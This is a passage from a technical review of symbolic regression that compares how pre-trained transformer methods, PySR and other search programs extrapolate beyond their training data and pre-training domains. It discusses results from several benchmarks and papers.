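|---|---|---|
| True formula | x⁴ − x³ + x² − y | 4x⁴ + 3x³ + 2x² + x |
| Returned formula | 0.98x⁴ − 0.764x³ + 1.74x − y − 1.02 | 3.79x⁴ + 0.00316x⁷ + 4.36x³ + 2.59 |
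| R² | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

The formula for Livermore-5 is missing the true formula's x² term and has an extra term in x. It is within 0.08 of the true value for x between 1 and 4, but at x = −2 and y = 0 it gives 17.3 instead of 28. The formula for Livermore-6 has an extra x⁷ term. At x = 10 this term contributes 31,600, and the formula's value is 71% too high.

The Livermore recovery rate of 41% corresponds to nine of the 22 problems. If those nine include these two, the correct rate is 32%, still well above the rates of the other three transformers.

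The criterion can also be too strict. For 3.39x³ + 2.12x² + 1.78x, UniSymNet returned 1.34x + 3.39(x + 0.208)³ − 0.031, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. This expands to 3.39x³ + 2.115x² + 1.78x − 0.0005, which is the true formula with one constant off by 0.2%, and it would extrapolate almost perfectly. The two Livermore formulas would not, yet they count as successes. Measuring the error in the outer region directly would have ranked all three correctly.

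### ViSymRe on noisy data

The second comparison comes from *ViSymRe* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2024). All five of its authors also worked on UniSymNet, so the two comparisons are not independent. ViSymRe is a transformer trained on 50 million artificial examples, each consisting of a formula, its data points and pictures of its graph. For formulas with many inputs, the pictures show flat slices in random directions. A user has no picture of an unknown formula, so during pre-training ViSymRe also learns to predict the picture's features from the data points alone.

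ViSymRe also handles large and small numbers differently from E2E. E2E's rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1 can complicate the formula. If x = σx′ + μ, then

x² = σ²x′² + 2σμx′ + μ²,

so the transformer has to write three terms instead of one. ViSymRe only divides each variable by a power of ten. Inputs with a median size of 3,000 become inputs with a median size of 3, and x² remains a single term with a different constant. In a test on eleven formulas with inputs or constants of extreme size, this was the only scaling method with which ViSymRe reliably recovered the true structure.

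After fitting, the system removes negligible coefficients and rounds the others to nearby simple numbers, for example 2.4999 to 2.5. When the true constant is simple, rounding keeps small errors from growing with distance from the training range. Textbook formulas usually have simple constants, but measured laws often don't.

The extrapolation test covered twice the training range of every formula and added noise at a level of 0.01 to the training data. It compared ViSymRe and other formula-finding methods, including PySR, NeSymReS and TPSR, with an MLP, SVR and a random forest. A random forest, like extra-trees, can't predict more than the largest output in its training data.

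The MLP, SVR and random forest fitted the training range very well, but their errors rose sharply on the doubled range, where the formula-finding methods did better. ViSymRe had low median and peak errors on both ranges, while the other formula-finding methods had clearly higher median errors on the doubled range. Li, Yin and colleagues attribute these higher errors to formulas that fit the noise. They report the results only as plotted error distributions.

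The three conventional models each had one fixed setting. The MLP had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, and the SVR had C = 10 and ε = 0.1. Tuning like Martius and Lampert's would probably not reverse the result here, but it could change its size, especially for SVR.

Unlike the UniSymNet comparison, this one includes the training ranges and the formulas that ViSymRe returned in its main tests. They show that testing on a doubled range can miss large errors farther out. For the hyperbolic sine, (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, trained between −1 and 1, ViSymRe returned x + 0.173x³ with an R² of 0.9999. This is close to the first two terms of the function's power series, x + x³/6. On the doubled range, from −2 to 2, the formula still has an R² of 0.998. From −4 to 4, R² drops to 0.87, and at x = 4 the formula gives 15.1 instead of 27.3.

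A worse case is x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, for which ViSymRe returned

−0.203x + 0.417e^(2.723x) − 0.43e^(x²),

again with an R² of 0.9999 between −1 and 1. The table compares it with a tangent-line continuation, the idealised behaviour of a ReLU network.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 62 | 363 |
| ViSymRe's formula | 5.0 | 72.8 | −2,013 |
| Tangent line from x = 1 | 5 | 20 | 35 |

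At x = 2, the edge of the doubled range, the formula is off by 11 and the tangent line by 42. At x = 3, the formula is off by 2,376 and the tangent line by 328. The formula would therefore beat the network on a test that ended at 2 but lose to it on one that reached 3. This reversal comes from the term e^(x²), which causes little error near zero but soon exceeds everything else.

ViSymRe does not usually fail in this way. In the same list it recovered eight of the twelve Nguyen formulas, including x³ + x² + x. The other four were wrong or slightly off, and a user could not tell this from their R² values. Li, Yin and colleagues also say that the system may struggle when a dataset differs strongly from its artificial training data. Independent tests have examined this problem more closely.

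### E2E and TPSR at larger scales

In the third case, the decoder receives feedback on the formulas it writes. E2E normally generates several complete formulas, fits their constants and keeps the best, so the fit doesn't affect how the model writes them. TPSR uses the same pre-trained transformer without further training, but chooses each symbol with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several continuations before committing to one.

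The search treats each partial formula as a point in a tree, with one branch for each possible next symbol. It repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current partial formula, it follows the most promising branches. It prefers branches that have led to good formulas, that the transformer considers probable, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It adds a new symbol from among those that the transformer rates most probable.
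3. The transformer completes the formula by beam search, the optimiser fits the constants, and the program computes a reward.
4. The program passes the reward back to every branch on the path, and each branch keeps the highest reward it has received.

The reward combines accuracy and brevity:

r = 1/(1 + NMSE) + λ exp(−l/L).

NMSE is the mean squared error divided by the mean square of the outputs, l is the number of symbols in the formula and L is the maximum length. The user chooses λ, which sets how much brevity counts. For example, if L is 200 and λ is 0.1, a formula with 30 symbols receives 0.009 less for brevity than one with 10, so its NMSE must be about 0.009 lower to make up for this. With λ = 0, a formula that fits the training data better always scores higher, however long it is.

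A length penalty can therefore also lead the search to reject the correct formula. For example, the search would prefer a wrong formula with 10 symbols and an NMSE of 0.005 to a correct one with 30 symbols.

The extrapolation tests used inputs spread up to 16 times as widely as the training inputs. Without the complexity penalty, TPSR fitted the training data best but did poorly when the spread was more than 8 times as wide. This is probably because its formulas contained extra terms. A spurious 0.01x⁴ term, for example, adds only 0.01 at x = 1 but about 41 at x = 8. The penalty discourages such terms.

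This matches the Nguyen results above, where TPSR's formulas averaged 15.9 symbols and operations and E2E's averaged 22.8. TPSR's shorter formulas were closer to the true ones, but TPSR recovered the true formula in only 8% of runs, and E2E in none.

The test at larger scales compares TPSR only with E2E and with itself at different values of λ, so it doesn't show how an MLP or SVR would perform at 16 times the training spread. Some of the stretched test inputs also still fall within the training range (about 20% at a scale of 8 for a single normally distributed input), so the failure outside that range is probably worse than the overall score suggests.

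## Pre-trained formula writers outside their pre-training domain

UniSymNet and ViSymRe were tested by their developers. In *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) tested five pre-trained methods built by other groups, and deliberately moved the training data away from the inputs used in pre-training. Their University of Jena study also covers PySR, several other search programs and ordinary polynomial regression.

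### Two meanings of "outside"

The force on a charge q in an electric field E is F = qE. Suppose a physicist measures this force for charges and fields between 20 and 30 and gives the data to E2E, the transformer by Kamienny and colleagues. More than 99% of E2E's pre-training inputs lay between −3 and 3, so these data are outside its pre-training domain, and E2E may produce a wrong formula even after the data are rescaled. Predicting the force on a charge of 50 is a second problem, because that charge is outside the training range, where a formula that fitted the measurements may fail. Only this second problem applies to PySR, which starts a new search for each dataset and has no pre-training domain.

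Voigt and colleagues ran E2E on this law with three datasets. All three formulas were close to the true law near their own data. The last two columns show their predictions for larger values.

| Location of the data | E2E's formula | At q = E = 10 (truth 100) | At q = E = 100 (truth 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pre-training domain | 0.998qE | 99.8 | 9,980 |
| A smaller box inside it | 1.01qE + 0.002q⁴ + 0.002E³ | 123 | 212,100 |
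| Outside it | 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E | 101.8 | 10,198 |

The formula from the smaller box does worst by far, because its q⁴ term eventually outgrows qE. The formula from outside the pre-training domain also has two unnecessary terms, but it stays within about 2% of the truth. A wrong formula can therefore still extrapolate well, so a test has to measure both whether the formula is correct and how well it extrapolates.

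E2E did better in this example than in the main test, where it recovered none of the 144 formulas, although they include this same product. Its formula here, 0.998qE, counts as recovered because it differs from the true one only by a constant factor.

### Finding the formula

The 144 formulas come from SRBench. For each one, Voigt and colleagues drew 255 training points from a method's whole pre-training domain, from a smaller box inside it, or from a box that did not overlap it. The non-overlapping boxes started from a random point with coordinates between −100 and 100 and had sides of up to 200. A box only had to lie outside the domain along one input to avoid overlapping it, so the other inputs could still have values from the pre-training domain.

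| Method | Pre-training domain | Maximum inputs | Recovery, whole domain | Recovery, smaller box | Recovery, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | −10 to 10 | 3 | 31% | 24% | 4% |
| TPSR | as E2E | 10 | 35% | 32% | 6% |
| SymFormer | −5 to 5 | 2 | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| TF4SR | 0.1 to 10 | 6 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| E2E | about −3 to 3 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PySR | – | – | 45% | 44% | 40% |
| Enumeration of short formulas | – | – | 35% | 35% | 35% |
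| Operon (genetic programming) | – | – | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| Polynomial regression | – | – | 13% | 13% | 13% |

When the data leave the pre-training domain, NeSymReS and TPSR recover over 80% fewer formulas, while PySR recovers about 10% fewer. Outside the domain, even polynomial regression finds more formulas than any of the transformers, because many textbook laws, such as qE or ½mv², are low-degree polynomials.

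TPSR uses E2E's transformer but recovers 35% where E2E recovers none. Its search rewards short formulas, and E2E's formulas averaged about 20 operators, compared with 7 or 8 for PySR's. But the search relies on the transformer to suggest symbols. Outside the pre-training domain those suggestions are poor, and TPSR does much worse than enumerating short formulas.

TF4SR, a transformer for positive inputs, recovers very few formulas even inside its own domain. Its pre-training points were spaced logarithmically, which crowded them towards zero, whereas the test points were spread evenly. Voigt and colleagues suspect that this difference was the main cause of the failure. If they are right, a model can fail on data within its pre-training range when the points are distributed differently.

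The transformers recovered fewer of the more complicated formulas, even with data from the whole pre-training domain. NeSymReS and TPSR recovered nearly 80% of formulas with at most four operators, about 40% of those with five to eight, and almost none of those with more than eight.

Some of the same group later built ERBench, whose 1,000 test formulas are secret. Kahlmeyer and colleagues report that PySR recovered 29% of them and E2E none. Operon also recovered none, though it had recovered 23% of the SRBench formulas. Another genetic programming tool, gplearn, recovered 5%. So search doesn't guarantee success either.

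### How failures enter the averages

Voigt and colleagues also measured R² at new points from the training range and at points from a separate region. For example, a model trained between −5 and 5 might be tested between 6 and 10.

| Average R² | Data from the pre-training domain: inside training range | Outside training range | Data from outside the domain: inside training range | Outside training range |
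|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| TPSR | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| NeSymReS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| PySR | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Polynomial regression | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

When the data come from the pre-training domain, TPSR performs better than PySR inside the training range and worse outside it. E2E fits data equally well inside and outside the pre-training domain, as expected given its rescaling, but its score falls by about a third outside the training range.

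The paper doesn't state how it scores failed fits, but its results strongly suggest that they count as 0. NeSymReS accepts at most three inputs. Its average R² is 0.80 on the formulas with up to three inputs, which make up about half of the set, and 0.39 on all of them, as we would expect if every formula it could not handle scored 0. If so, about half of its apparent weakness comes from this limit. On the formulas it accepts, it recovers 62% with data from the whole domain and 8% with data from outside.

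No average in the table is negative, although polynomials often extrapolate very badly. Polynomial regression recovered 13% of the formulas and has an average R² of 0.13 outside the training range. Scores of 1 for the recovered formulas and 0 for all the others would give exactly that average. Negative scores most likely count as 0. If so, the table shows how often a method extrapolates well but not how large its errors are when it fails.

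If the 45% of formulas that PySR recovered score 1 outside the training range, the remaining 55% must average about 0.29 to give its overall 0.61. This suggests that PySR extrapolates well mainly when it finds the formula. E2E averages 0.39 without recovering any formulas, but the formulas that PySR missed are probably harder, so this doesn't make E2E the better curve fitter.

### One formula refitted to many laws

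E2E's long formulas average an R² of 0.56 inside the training range, so it is unclear what they capture. Voigt and colleagues ran E2E on one randomly chosen two-input physics problem and kept the structure of the formula it wrote, which had 12 free constants. They then refitted only the constants to the other two-input problems from the Feynman lectures, and repeated the procedure with three and four inputs.

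| Average R² after refitting (number of constants) | Two inputs, 14 problems | Three inputs, 33 problems | Four inputs, 27 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One E2E structure | 0.989 (12) | 0.736 (18) | 0.679 (12) |
| Linear | 0.855 (3) | 0.679 (4) | 0.656 (5) |
| Quadratic | 0.981 (6) | 0.882 (10) | 0.891 (15) |
| Cubic | 0.996 (10) | 0.929 (20) | 0.949 (35) |
| Best formula without constants | 0.760 (0) | 0.782 (0) | 0.747 (0) |

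For laws with two inputs, a formula that E2E wrote for one law fits others almost perfectly. It can't be the correct formula for all of them, so its R² of 0.989 is not evidence that E2E discovered the law. A cubic polynomial, which is only a generic approximation, fits better with fewer constants.

The results with more inputs don't support Voigt and colleagues' description of the E2E structure as a universal approximator. With three inputs, a quadratic with 10 constants clearly beats the E2E structure with 18. So does the best formula with no fitted constants, which an exhaustive search chose separately for each problem. Their list of four-input laws that the E2E structure fits, with R² from 0.917 to 0.999, contains only the ten best cases.

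The data in this experiment also seem to have been easy to fit. A linear formula averages between 0.66 and 0.86 on these 74 problems. Those scores alone would bring its average over all 144 formulas to at least 0.36 if no score were negative, but linear regression averaged only 0.11 in the main test, which used data from the pre-training domain. Many laws are nearly linear over a narrow range of positive inputs, so a flexible formula can improve the fit only slightly.

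Such a fit guarantees little outside the fitted range. For example, the best cubic polynomial for 1/x between 1 and 5 has an R² of 0.997 there, but at x = 10 it gives −5.3, when the true value is 0.1.

### Shifting, scaling and noise on y = x²

Voigt and colleagues then took the very simple law y = x² and changed its training data step by step, with 50 runs at each step. NeSymReS and SymFormer recovered the formula when the data matched their pre-training, but recovery dropped sharply once the inputs were even slightly shifted or rescaled. TF4SR still worked at larger scales but not after a shift. With very little noise in the outputs, nearly all the methods failed, and only SymFormer still succeeded occasionally. Crowding the points towards one end of the range did less harm to NeSymReS and SymFormer.

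Shifting the input range makes the task harder for any method. The graph of x² is an obvious parabola between −5 and 5 but almost straight between 95 and 105, where the best straight line has an R² of 0.9998. With exact data a program can still detect the curvature, but noise soon hides it. The transformer also receives points that hardly resemble the parabolas from its pre-training.

Search programs are also affected, though less. Kahlmeyer and colleagues moved an interval of width 10 along the function eˣ − x³ and found that the recovery rates of two search programs depended on the interval's position. The two terms are about equal at x = 5, but at x = 10 the exponential is 22 times as large as the cube. Where the exponential is that much larger, a program that ranks candidates by fit gains little from finding the cube. Enumeration avoids this problem because it tries every short formula,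 regardless of how well similar formulas fit.

### Rescaling the inputs

Voigt and colleagues argue that rescaling every dataset to familiar input values, as E2E does, doesn't solve the problem. In pre-training, the transformer learns what a function looks like in one region, and rescaling changes the numbers on the axes but not the shape of the curve. If the function looks different outside that region, the rescaled curve will still differ from what the transformer saw in pre-training.

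As evidence, they cite E2E, which recovers nothing. But E2E differs from the other methods in several ways, including the many constants in its formulas. Their supplement contains a better test, in which they trained several versions of their own 86-million-parameter transformer, changing one thing at a time.

| Recovery on SRBench | Whole pre-training domain | Smaller box | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
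| Short formulas, no rescaling | 35% | 37% | 9% |
| Short formulas, rescaled inputs | 23% | 26% | 23% |
| Random formulas, no rescaling | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Rescaling raised recovery outside the domain from 9% to 23%, but lowered it inside from 35% to 23%. Voigt and colleagues also moved the data away from the original box in steps, up to 90 units beyond it. Recovery fell to nearly zero at the first step without rescaling, but declined slowly over the whole distance with it. Rescaling therefore helps considerably outside the domain, contrary to the main text, although PySR's 40% is still much higher.

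Outside the domain, the rescaled version still recovered products, quotients and simple powers, such as x₁x₂²/2, but failed on sines, cosines and more complicated fractions. This supports the argument about shapes. If z is the rescaled input and x = σz + μ, then x² becomes (σz + μ)², which is still a parabola. But sin(x) becomes sin(σz + μ), which can have a very different number of periods over the same range of z. A sine goes through about three periods between −10 and 10, and about sixteen between 20 and 120. Rescaling makes the two datasets equally wide but doesn't remove the extra periods.

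The last row of the table shows an even larger effect than rescaling. The short formulas came from a systematic list of small expressions that kept only one version of each function. When pre-training used randomly generated formulas instead, recovery fell from 35% to 3%. The choice of pre-training formulas therefore matters at least as much as the choice of input values.

### Formulas that pre-training did not include

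A new law can also be outside the pre-training domain because the transformer never trained on its formula. About half (51%) of the Feynman formulas appeared in the Jena transformer's pre-training data, but these made up 83% of the formulas it recovered. The transformer was about four and a half times as likely to recover a formula that had appeared in the data as one that had not.

Voigt and colleagues describe the 83% as successfully memorised. Another explanation is that short formulas are easier to recover and more likely to appear in a systematic list of short formulas. Their results on artificial formulas support this explanation. Their largest model recovered 15% of the formulas in its training set and 13% of new ones from the same source. If memory were the main factor, the gap would be much larger.

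Sato and Sato (2025), in *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Memorization Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, found a much stronger effect in NeSymReS. They trained it on 100,000 formulas, then tested it on 150 formulas with structures absent from the training set. Only 2.9% of the formulas it wrote had a new structure. The rest reused structures from training, so they could not have the right form. Its answers also fitted far worse than its answers to ordinary test formulas. The Jena transformer was trained on up to 16 million different formulas, which may explain why it did better on new ones.

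Sato and Sato also offer a theoretical reason. To choose the best last symbol of a formula, a program generally has to work out the value of everything before it. Assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and a width that grows only polynomially can do this for formulas of every length. The proof applies to a transformer working alone, and a system can avoid this limit by calculating partial results and feeding them back to the transformer. In their experiments, such feedback produced more new structures, but the fit didn't always improve.

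### A transformer trained on simpler formulas

Wang and colleagues released a transformer in October 2026 in response to the Jena findings. They blame poor extrapolation on the formulas used in pre-training, which they changed in two ways.

They removed superfluous constants. E2E's pre-training generator adds constants wherever a sum or a function argument allows. For example, the product x₁x₂ becomes c₀ + c₁x₁x₂, and sin x₁ becomes c₀ + sin(c₁ + c₂x₁). A transformer trained on such examples learns to write constants that the law doesn't need, and the optimiser then uses them to fit details of the training data.

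They also simplified each random formula with a program that collects like terms, cancels operations that undo each other, and sorts sums and products into a fixed order, so that x₂ + x₁ and x₁ + x₂ give the same target. To measure the effects of simplification and added constants, they trained four smaller transformers, one for each combination. The version with simplification and without added constants extrapolated best on both benchmarks.

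Earlier evidence on simplification was less favourable. *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences* (2022), which trained transformers to write formulas for number sequences, reports that simplification did not improve accuracy and harmed generalisation to unfamiliar values in the model for real numbers. However, sequences are a different task, and the result doesn't cover simplification combined with the removal of constants. The Jena comparison between short and random formulas is consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues.

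Like E2E, the new transformer reads rescaled inputs, but it learns to write the formula for the original ones. E2E writes a formula for the rescaled inputs z and then replaces each z with (x − μ)/σ. This puts the mean and standard deviation of the training data into the formula as constants, and small errors in how they combine can become large far from that data. Wang and colleagues skip this replacement and fit the constants directly to the original data.

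### Extrapolation at 128 training widths

Wang and colleagues tested their transformer on 99 SRBench formulas and on the 111 formulas of LSR-Transform, part of LLM-SRBench, a benchmark for methods that use language models. The table gives the share of formulas with an R² of at least 0.99 after every input has moved by up to 128 times its training width. A noise level of 0.1 means the noise in the training outputs has a standard deviation of a tenth of the outputs' root mean square. AI Feynman is a search program that looks for symmetries to break a problem into smaller ones.

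| Method | Time per SRBench formula | SRBench, no noise | SRBench, noise 0.01 | SRBench, noise 0.1 | LSR-Transform, no noise | LSR-Transform, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer by Wang and colleagues | 11 seconds | 57% | 58% | 26% | 45% | 12% |
| TPSR with E2E | – | 38% | – | under 5% | 10% | – |
| PySR, 1-minute budget | 1.3 minutes | 62% | 57% | 39% | 33% | 15% |
| PySR, 30-minute budget | 14 minutes | 78% | 67% | 51% | 54% | 35% |
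| AI Feynman | 7.5 hours | 69% | 33% | – | – | – |

Inside the training range, TPSR with E2E was the best method on SRBench, with 97% of formulas above the threshold. At 128 widths, only 38% were above it. The new transformer beat every method that took less than a minute per formula. Running TPSR's search on top of the new transformer made the results worse, even inside the training range. Wang and colleagues suspect that the search rewards a close fit more than a short formula.

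The threshold is very strict this far outside the training range. If both inputs ran from 1 to 5 in training, the product x₁x₂ is now about 265,000, but its standard deviation is only about 840. R² drops below 0.99 when the typical error exceeds a tenth of the standard deviation, or 84. A formula with the right structure would therefore fail if its constant factor were off by about 0.03%.

This affects the results with noise. If a method writes c·x₁x₂ and fits c to all 40,000 training points at a noise level of 0.1, the error in c is typically 0.05%, so the method would fail about half the time despite having found the law. A method that writes x₁x₂ has no constant to fit and passes. This is one way removing superfluous constants helps, and errors in such constants probably explain part of the collapse of TPSR with E2E. The low figures at a noise level of 0.1 therefore understate how often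 the methods find the right structure.

### Where search is still ahead

With 30 minutes, PySR beats the new transformer at 128 widths in every column. Language models can also beat the transformer when they run inside a search. LLM-SR, which used Gemini-3.5-flash to propose and improve formulas up to 1,000 times, reached 61% on LSR-Transform without noise, compared with 50% for PySR with a 30-minute budget and 47% for the new transformer. LLM-SR took about 2.2 hours per formula, and the 61% comes from a single run.

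The transformer's speed advantage depends on the comparison. PySR's times include about 40 seconds for starting its software, so its one-minute setting looks slower than it would be in a session with many datasets. In the Jena timings, PySR averaged 3.8 seconds per Feynman formula, while the 16-layer Jena transformer took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.3 on a graphics card. The larger speedup of 200 to 1,000 times that Voigt and colleagues quote compares their smallest transformer with the slowest search program. The new transformer also needed about two weeks of training on one high-end graphics card, which is worthwhile only if it is used on many datasets.

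Its most serious weakness appears when the dataset itself is outside the pre-training domain. SRBench and LSR-Transform inputs lie mostly between 1 and 5, not far from the small values around zero used in pre-training. LSR-Synth, another part of LLM-SRBench, uses physical ranges, such as temperatures from 273 to 543. The benchmark comes with its own test points inside and outside the training range.

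| Share of 129 LSR-Synth formulas solved, no noise | Inside the training range | Outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer by Wang and colleagues | 17% | 6% |
| The same, with E2E's kind of replacement | 57% | 19% |
| PySR, 10-second budget | 65% | 26% |
| PySR, 1-minute budget | 92% | 49% |
| PySR, 30-minute budget | 99% | 70% |

When Wang and colleagues replaced each z with (x − μ)/σ, as E2E does, the transformer solved three times as many problems. On materials problems, whose inputs lie furthest from the pre-training domain, the share solved inside the training range rose from 26% to 84%. But the replacement made extrapolation over long distances much worse. On SRBench at a noise level of 0.1, this version solved 89% of the formulas inside the training range and under 5% at 128 widths. Users therefore have to choose between better results on unfamiliar datasets and better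 results on distant test points. Even the version that did better on LSR-Synth did worse there than PySR with a 10-second budget.

Wang and colleagues plan to draw their pre-training inputs from ranges that span several orders of magnitude. There is some evidence that such variety helps. Saegert and Köthe (2026), in *Breaking the Simplification Bottleneck in Amortized Neural Symbolic Regression*, trained transformers on 512 million simplified examples. They drew the limits of each input's range at random, with a standard deviation of 10, and removed from pre-training any formula that matched a test formula. They tested the models on 115 formulas with physically realistic input ranges and counted a fit as successful only if its R² was above 0.9999999.

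Their system, Flash-ANSR, did much better than NeSymReS and E2E and about as well as PySR. With more computing time, its formulas became shorter, while PySR's became longer. This weakens Voigt and colleagues' conclusion that more or more varied pre-training data are unlikely to solve the problem. They had measured the effect of more data only inside the pre-training domain, where recovery of the Feynman formulas rose from 34% to 50% as the pre-training set grew from 1 million to 16 million formulas.

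## Extrapolation in the shared benchmarks

In most of the tests described so far, individual teams chose their own formulas and test ranges. Researchers also run their methods on shared benchmarks, whose rankings largely determine which methods count as the state of the art. The best-known benchmark, SRBench, doesn't test extrapolation. Its extension SRBench++ has a single extrapolation task. Newer benchmarks for methods that use language models have separate "out-of-distribution" test sets, but many of these are closer to the training data than the name suggests.

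### SRBench and its random split

The 2021 edition of SRBench compared 14 symbolic regression methods with 7 other machine learning methods on 252 datasets. According to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), 130 of these have a known formula, either a law from the Feynman lectures or a differential equation, and 122 don't. Aldeia and colleagues note that about half of the 122 are variations on one family of artificial functions, the Friedman datasets, and that this biased the results.

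SRBench trains on a random three quarters of each dataset and tests on the rest. With n training points, a test point lies outside the training range of a given input with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 0.3% for 750 training points. Such points are usually only just outside. They are more common in small datasets with many inputs. One dataset on crime in US states has 47 rows and 13 inputs, so about half of its test points would lie outside the range of at least one input if the inputs were independent. Even in that dataset, most of a test point's inputs stay within range.

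The ranking therefore concerns interpolation. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) summarises it: programs based on genetic programming did best on real-world tables, and their formulas were often as accurate as the models people usually consider best for such data. A user who wants a readable formula may thus lose little accuracy, but the ranking doesn't show whether the formula also extrapolates better.

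For datasets with a known formula, SRBench also reports a recovery rate, which gives indirect evidence about extrapolation. Its check accepts a formula that differs from the true one by an added constant or a constant factor, but not both, so it would reject 2x² + 2x + 3 as a recovery of x² + x.

### One extrapolation task in SRBench++

In 2022, the group behind SRBench held a competition with separate tasks for noise, irrelevant inputs, recovery and extrapolation. *SRBench++*, by de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, reports the results again with further analysis. Teams submitted their programs without knowing the tasks. Of the 12 programs, two failed a qualifying round against linear regression and one arrived too late for the main tasks, so nine attempted the extrapolation task.

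That task uses the function on which Fall later tested selection rules:

f(x) = erf(0.22x) + 0.17 sin(5.5x).

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and the sine adds a small ripple. The training range (−15 to 15) and the test range (15 to 40) were also the ones that Fall used. The data had three levels of noise.

The noise makes the ripple very hard to find. Its standard deviation is about 0.20, 0.29 or 0.44 (0.23, 0.33 or 0.5 times that of the outputs), while the ripple is only 0.17 high. The ripple also goes through 26 cycles inside the training range, so a sine noticeably improves the fit only if the search starts with a frequency within about 0.2 of 5.5. No program included the sine, and De Franca and colleagues call for a broader investigation of why. The size of the noise and the number of cycles probably explain much of it.

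Outside the training range, the true outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.12, so small errors can lower R² sharply. A model that stays at 1 scores about 0, but one that returns to the training outputs' mean, 0, scores −69 if the test outputs are noise-free. An idealised tanh network would therefore do much better than an idealised SVR on this task, and about as well as a formula that contains only the error function.

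Most of the nine programs did badly, often with a negative R² even at the lowest noise level, and the chart of their scores extends to −80. De Franca and colleagues give no extrapolation ranking in numbers. They describe the best formula at each noise level, judged by accuracy and simplicity together:

| Noise | Program | Behaviour of its formula |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Operon | Very close to the true curve |
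| Medium | uDSR | Followed part of the training range, but was far off outside it |
| High | QLattice | Followed the error function, without the ripple |

The description of Operon's formula as "close" seems to conflict with the statement that no program included the sine, unless "close" refers only to the error function. uDSR, which combines a pre-trained transformer with genetic programming and linear models, had the best combined score at medium noise, but its formula extrapolated badly. That score rewards short formulas as well as accuracy, so the winning formula may not extrapolate well.

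Over all the tasks with known formulas, Operon had the best R², followed by QLattice and PS-Tree, a program that fits separate formulas to different parts of the data. When simplicity and task-specific scores also counted, QLattice came first, followed by PySR and uDSR, and PS-Tree came last. The differences among the top five were not statistically significant. Operon and QLattice are near the top both for accuracy and in the extrapolation examples, but one function is not enough to rank the programs on extrapolation. The extrapolation task included no MLP or SVR. De Franca and colleagues cite an earlier study of plastic extrusion as evidence that formulas extrapolate better than neural networks, but their own benchmark doesn't test this.

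The competition's real-data task was to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. The organisers alternated five weeks of training data with three weeks of test data so that the training data would sample the whole period. Most of the test weeks therefore lay between training weeks, and for those weeks the programs had been trained on later data that a real forecaster would not have had.

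### The 2025 revision

The revised SRBench by Aldeia and colleagues tests 25 methods, all symbolic, on 24 datasets. It keeps the random split and adds no extrapolation task. The paper mentions extrapolation only in its summary of SRBench++. It calls for standard tuning, time limits, rules for retiring unmaintained programs and more attention to energy use.

Another change makes extrapolation failures less visible. Each method runs 30 times on each dataset, and the main chart uses the best of those runs for the 12 datasets without a formula. A method that fails badly in 29 runs and succeeds in one would look as good as a method that always succeeds.

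The other 12 datasets come from well-known laws and empirical relationships, and one of them shows what a good score can hide. It contains the six planets that Kepler knew, with their distances from the sun and their orbital periods. Kepler's third law says that the period grows as the distance to the power 1.5. Aldeia and colleagues list, for each dataset, the returned formula closest to the accepted one in size and accuracy. For Kepler's data it is

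1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

with an R² of 1.00. Both variables are in standardised units, with mean 0 and variance 1. Because tanh never exceeds 1, this formula never exceeds 2.76 standardised units, or about 37 years if all six planets set the scale. It therefore gives Uranus and Neptune periods of about 37 years, when the true values are 84 and 165. Closeness in size and accuracy is no guarantee that two formulas behave alike beyond Saturn.

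For most of these datasets, the programs found formulas that were either longer and more accurate than the accepted one or shorter and less accurate. Only one program found an accepted law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period.

### The LLM-SR problems

A method that uses knowledge of the subject might avoid a mistake like the tanh formula for the planets. In LLM-SR, a general-purpose language model receives a short description of the problem and its variables, then writes candidate formulas as small Python functions with placeholders for up to ten constants. An optimiser fits the constants, and the program scores each formula by its squared error on the training data. The program then gives the model two of the better formulas and prompts it for an improved one. Ten separate populations of formulas keep the search varied.

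Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, tested the method on four problems, each with a test set that they call out-of-domain:

- Two simulated oscillators with invented forces ran from t = 0 to 50. The outside test was the first 20 time units. For a damped oscillator this is a sensible choice, because the early swings are usually the widest.
- The growth rate of *E. coli* bacteria depended on population density, nutrient concentration, temperature and acidity, through a formula with invented terms for the last two. The outside test covered conditions beyond the region of the training data.
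- The stress in an aluminium alloy under stretching came from real measurements at six temperatures between 20 and 300 °C. The outside test was the data for 200 °C, which lies between the training temperatures, so this is interpolation in temperature.

The table gives the normalised squared error, which is 1 − R², first inside the training range and then on the test outside it. LLM-SR ran for about 2,500 rounds of four formulas each, and the search programs ran for over 2 million iterations.

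| Error inside / outside | Oscillator 1 | Oscillator 2 | Bacterial growth | Aluminium stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 | <0.0001 / 0.0005 | <0.0001 / <0.0001 | 0.021 / 0.026 | 0.021 / 0.052 |
| LLM-SR with Mixtral | <0.0001 / 0.0002 | 0.0030 / 0.029 | 0.003 / 0.004 | 0.016 / 0.095 |
| PySR | 0.0009 / 0.31 | 0.0002 / 0.010 | 0.038 / 1.01 | 0.033 / 0.13 |
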